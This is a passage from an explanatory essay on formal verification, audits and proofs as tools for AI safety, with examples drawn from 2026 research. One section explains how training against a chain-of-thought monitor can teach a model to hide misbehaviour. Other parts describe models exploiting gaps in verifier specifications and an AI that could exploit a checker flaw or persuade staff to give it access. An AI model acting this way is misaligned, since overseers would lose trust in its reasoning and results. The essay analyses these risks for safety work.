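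The auditor also has to know that the tested model is the one people use. For a frozen model, the auditor can check this by comparing fingerprints of the weights. A model that learns in use has a new fingerprint after every update, so the auditor needs another link between the approved version and the current one. A log of the updates could provide it, although someone would have to check the log. If the developer has certified a box of parameter values, the auditor only has to confirm that each current weight lies in its interval, which takes two comparisons per weight and requires no record of the training.

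The training procedure matters more when the guarantee depends on it. For abstract gradient training, a proof of training could confirm that the developer clipped the gradients as required, but it couldn't show how many examples an attacker had altered before the developer committed to the data.

In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask which evidence they can review directly and which needs independent assessment. It also proposes that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning supports using verifiers that produce proof certificates.

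### When the audit becomes a training target

Some audits rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A monitor, often another language model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

If a developer penalised the model in training whenever the monitor flagged it, the number of flags would probably fall, but it could do so for two different reasons. The invented figures below show the problem.

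| Situation | Tasks with misbehaviour | Share the monitor catches | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| After training, if the model behaves better | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| After training, if the model hides it better | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |

An auditor who sees only the last column can't tell the second row from the third. The penalty is also the same for both rows, because it depends only on the flags. Researchers have found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to keep misbehaving without revealing it in their written reasoning.

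In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that it keeps the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work during training. A grader that never sees the reasoning can't directly reward the model for making it look harmless. However, the developer gives up an easy way to penalise bad plans that the model openly writes down. Withholding the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it is honest, because the graders still score the final answer, and training that changes how a model writes its answers may also change how it writes its reasoning.

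Certified training also puts a check into the loss, but a network that passes a sound verifier can't violate the property. A monitor that reads text has no such guarantee, and training against one may produce texts that it misjudges. Similarly, training against an unsound verifier, such as one that ignores rounding, could produce a network that passes but violates the property.

Keeping a signal out of the loss only partly protects it. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags also selects for models that the monitor misjudges, although far more weakly than gradient training would. The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping a second monitor or a set of test tasks that the developer never sees, but has to replace them once the developer has used the results to decide what to change.

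## Can proofs cover the most capable AI systems?

The networks that verifiers can handle are far smaller than the most capable AI systems. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. Proofs may still help even if nobody can verify the whole model, because they can also cover the ordinary software around it or a single output, such as a program or a plan.

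### The case for proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A system more capable than its testers might fool them on every test they can think of, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could let an AI they don't trust search for both a program and a proof about it, and rely only on a small proof checker. For neural networks, Tegmark and Omohundro propose working out the algorithm a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and verifying that code.

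*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a framework with three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

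The shield for the hot water tank already had all three parts: a model of the water level, a set of rules and a game solver. Dalrymple and colleagues want to build these parts for much larger systems. They also accept weaker guarantees than a full proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, and let people build the world model by hand or learn it from data.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this framework through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The plan was for an AI to help build a "gatekeeper", a verified component that checks another system's actions in a task such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA originally intended to fund specialised AI for the modelling and proving, but it has since shifted its focus to the languages and software that people and general-purpose AI models can use to write world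 models, specifications and proofs.

### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) points out that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only if the symbols describe the world correctly. One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. Engineers could perhaps prove that it refuses every sequence on a list. To prove that no permitted sequence can harm a person, they would need a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists, along with precise measurements of that person's body. Dickson doubts that AI will supply such models before the dangers arrive. He adds that a proof can't show that a physical machine matches the one it describes, so someone has to keep inspecting the machine.

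A commenter on Dickson's post accepts some of his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims, but objects that he treats the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same as theirs without engaging with its details.

A world model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen, as long as what happens is among the possibilities it allows. The car from the earlier example needed 25 metres to stop. If engineers aren't sure of the road surface, they can assume only that the car brakes at least half as hard. The stopping distance in the proof doubles to 50 metres, and the car has to drive more cautiously, but the proof now covers wet roads too. This works for braking because a single number can describe the worst case. Nobody knows a similar bound for the effects of DNA on people, except one so cautious that the system would refuse almost every order for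 DNA.

Doubts about the world model also limit what a proof can add. Suppose a proof shows that a plan fails with probability at most 0.1 percent if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 2 percent chance that the model is wrong. The overall bound is then about 2.1 percent. Even a proof that the plan never fails if the model is right would lower the bound only to 2 percent.

A different objection comes from mathematical logic. In 2026, Apostol Vassilev extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI and claimed that no finite set of guardrails (filters on prompts and answers) can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev has to assume that the guardrails let a rich variety of prompts through, because a single rule that refuses everything would stop every adversarial prompt.

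### Proofs about the software around a model

Some advocates of formal methods have a narrower aim than Tegmark and Omohundro. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* rejects writing alignment down as a specification and proving that an AI meets it, arguing that an optimizer would exploit any formula for human values. The author is more interested in ordinary programs, where a formula can capture what people want.

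Such programs also surround an AI model, including the sandbox that isolates it from other machines, the access-control system that limits which files it may open, and the libraries that read its inputs. Their code doesn't change when the model learns, so a proof about them holds whatever the model's weights are.

Until recently, such proofs took too much effort for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at 20 person-years. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

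The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test calls a library through a particular entry point and reports any crash. Anthropic's model Claude turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical property of the compiled program, then wrote a proof for the proof assistant Rocq to check. When Claude found a bug, it patched the code.

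For 239 entry points, the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug in an image decoder that a fuzzer would be unlikely to reach, because it appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

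The proofs assume a single-threaded program that contains all its own library code and runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux is accurate. Most servers use other processors, and the proofs don't cover versions compiled for x86 or Arm chips. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the result as a proof of security properties, and the company stresses that verified software can still have bugs. For example, an image decoder that turned every picture black would satisfy the no-crash property. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes and has invited others to check them.

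Other groups have started to cover more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what Leip's team believes is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program with the standard C library built in. Proofs about compiled code don't depend on the compiler being correct. A Google DeepMind team went beyond proving the absence of crashes and verified the Signal messaging app's encryption code, as compiled for Arm processors, against a specification of what it should compute. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the protocol's mathematics and another 5.3 million to connect it to the individual machine instructions.

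Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert both turned out to have bugs despite years of expert review, though Tom's Hardware calls earlier verified programs such as seL4 "bulletproof" in practice. Once a checker has accepted a proof, nobody has to read it, but someone still has to read the definitions and the models of the processor and Linux, because a mistake in any of them can make the proof worthless. Keles therefore wants people to say which properties of a program they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified software".

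Even a perfect proof about a sandbox or an access-control system covers only that software. If an AI model persuades an employee to give it access to a file, correct access-control code will let it open the file.

### Outputs that come with a proof

George Necula's proof-carrying code, introduced in the 1990s, lets a computer safely run a program from a supplier it doesn't trust:

1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as "the program never reads outside its own memory".
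2. The supplier sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's computer works out from the program and the policy exactly what the proof has to establish, and checks that it does.
4. If the check succeeds, the program can run without further monitoring for that policy.

Suppose the program adds up the entries of a list with positions 0 to n − 1. The proof has to show that every position the program reads lies in that range. If someone changes the loop so that it also reads position n, the old proof no longer matches the program and the check fails.

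An AI model can supply programs, each with its own proof. The user then needs no guarantee about the model's weights, which may change every day. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing is one of the best uses of language models because a checker rejects any step the model has made up. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

The user still has to trust the checker, and a capable model may find a flaw in it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a flaw in Lean. For a request to read one byte from an impossibly distant position in a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. By evaluating the same expression both ways, the researchers could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from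 that contradiction. The exploit depended on Lean's option to run compiled code inside a proof, which means trusting the compiler as well as Lean's small core program, the kernel. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the underlying memory problem about 90 minutes after the report.

Users can reduce this risk by forbidding that option and running more than one checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean's kernel has versions in several programming languages, which are unlikely to all have the same bug.

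A plan can come with a proof in the same way if the user supplies a world model. Suppose a robot plans to take five steps towards a wall 6 metres away, and the world model says that each step covers between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. The robot will travel at most 5.5 metres, so the plan is safe. If the floor is slippery and a step can cover 1.3 metres, the robot may travel 6.5 metres and hit the wall, even though the proof was valid. For a plan to run a company or a clinical trial, the world model would have to include how people react.

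Much of what language models produce is neither a program nor a plan based on a precise model. An answer to a medical question, for example, can't come with a useful proof until someone has defined what makes such an answer safe.

### Proofs about the model itself

A direct proof about a language model has to deal with attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different words. Attention gives each word a weight, and the weights always add up to 1. Suppose there are two words, both with value 1, and changes to the input can move the first weight p anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is

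p·1 + (1 − p)·1 = 1

whatever p is. Interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent and gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. A zonotope avoids this by writing both weights in terms of the same unknown e between −1 and 1. The weights are 0.5 + 0.1e and 0.5 − 0.1e, so e cancels in the sum and the output is exactly 1.

In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Gregory Bonaert and colleagues used a form of zonotope to prove that some transformer classifiers keep the same answer even if someone replaces every word in a text with any of its listed synonyms. Their bounds weren't exact, because attention multiplies and exponentiates uncertain numbers.

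GPT-type networks, the subject of ZonoGPT (Duong and colleagues, 2026), raise a further problem when they generate text, because each token (a word or part of a word) they produce becomes part of the next input. If the bounds leave three possible tokens at each of 20 steps, the proof has to cover about 3.5 billion different texts, unless the verifier can treat many of them together.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten such proofs using an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained small transformers to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A computer can run the network on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000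 tokens would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

The networks had one layer with a single attention head. They learned to pay the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A simplified version shows how this helps. Suppose each number t gets a score of 3t, and attention is proportional to e raised to the score. If the largest number appears once and the other three are each at least 1 smaller, it gets at least

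1/(1 + 3e⁻³) = 87 percent

of the attention. This one calculation covers every input of that kind. (If the largest number appears more than once, its copies together get even more.)

Real weights don't follow such a neat formula. If every score can be off by up to 0.5, the smallest gap between scores falls from 3 to 2, and the guaranteed share of attention falls to 71 percent. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. A short proof has to assume the worst-case error for each unexplained piece, and these errors add up.

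A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which 1,000 unexplained terms of up to 0.01 each add up to 10. If the terms behave like independent random errors, their total is usually around 0.3 or less. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) proposes developing "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. The resulting estimates might apply to much larger networks than proofs can, but they don't guarantee anything, and an attacker could look for inputs on which the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

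Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative, extracting the algorithm and discarding the network, has also worked on small examples. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues automatically turned small recurrent networks into Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers. These tasks have short, exact algorithms, but much of what a language model has learned may not. In that case, the extracted program would be as hard to verify as the network.

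*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", even for a small model with a few billion parameters. Nobody has yet proved a useful safety property of a language model that large. The speaker also argues that a proof's conclusions become irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. That claim is too strong if the proof leaves enough margin for rounding errors, though a network with many layers would probably need a very large margin.

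A useful proof also needs a formal definition of the property to be proved, which a larger computer or a better bounding method wouldn't supply. Gross and colleagues could define the right answer in one line, but even then they bounded only average accuracy over all inputs, which allowed some wrong answers. A guarantee that a language model never helps an attacker would need a definition of "help", which is difficult for the same reason as defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

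### Cheaper proofs and the specifications they need

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem. But the theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries.

Software rarely comes with a formal statement of what to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes the effort of specifying a program from the effort of proving it correct, and notes that even in mathematics, experts once needed a month to state a single modern theorem in Lean.

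An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much a specification helps in finding bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the company gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs. In one method, the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for the place where the argument failed. In the other, it reviewed the code as a programmer would. The table shows how many bugs the model found when it had to infer the violated rule from the code and when the researchers supplied the rule.

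| Method | Rule inferred | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review | 11 | 20 |

The model could reason about every one of these bugs once the researchers told it what the code was supposed to do. The comparison probably overstates the value of a complete specification, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke, which narrowed the model's search.

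A weak specification becomes a bigger problem when a model is trained to satisfy a verifier. Tan rewarded language models for programs that passed the verification tool Dafny, and the average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Many of the specifications had gaps, and the models had learned to exploit them instead of solving the intended tasks. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

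Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts sixteen vulnerabilities in six cryptographic projects that rely on tools from the firm Cryspen, including wrong specifications and false proofs. It reports that the specification of one standard encryption method had contained an error since its first version in 2024. The proof that would have compared the code with this specification was marked "admitted", meaning the tool accepted it without checking, but the project's status page listed that part as verified. These are a critic's findings about another firm's work. Cryspen's own *The strengths and limits of formal verification* says of an earlier library that a proof about the source code isn't an unconditional proof about the program that runs, because users still have to trust the verification tools, the compilers and any unverified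 code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a firm that sells help with these tasks, but the evidence from Tan and Anthropic's bug tests also supports their conclusion.

Writing specifications is less of a bottleneck when many programs can share one. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries in weeks because no program should crash and the existing fuzz tests contained the expected outcomes. Cryptography has published standards, so in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) could take their specifications from shared libraries and leave AI provers to complete the proofs. Nobody has a comparable library for honesty or harmlessness.

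AI can also draft the specifications, as Gemini agents did for Signal, but someone has to check that the drafts express what people want. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents flagged 1 percent of the codebase for human review. If that means 1 percent of the 6.5 million lines of Lean, the team still had about 65,000 lines to read and had to trust that the agents had flagged the right ones.
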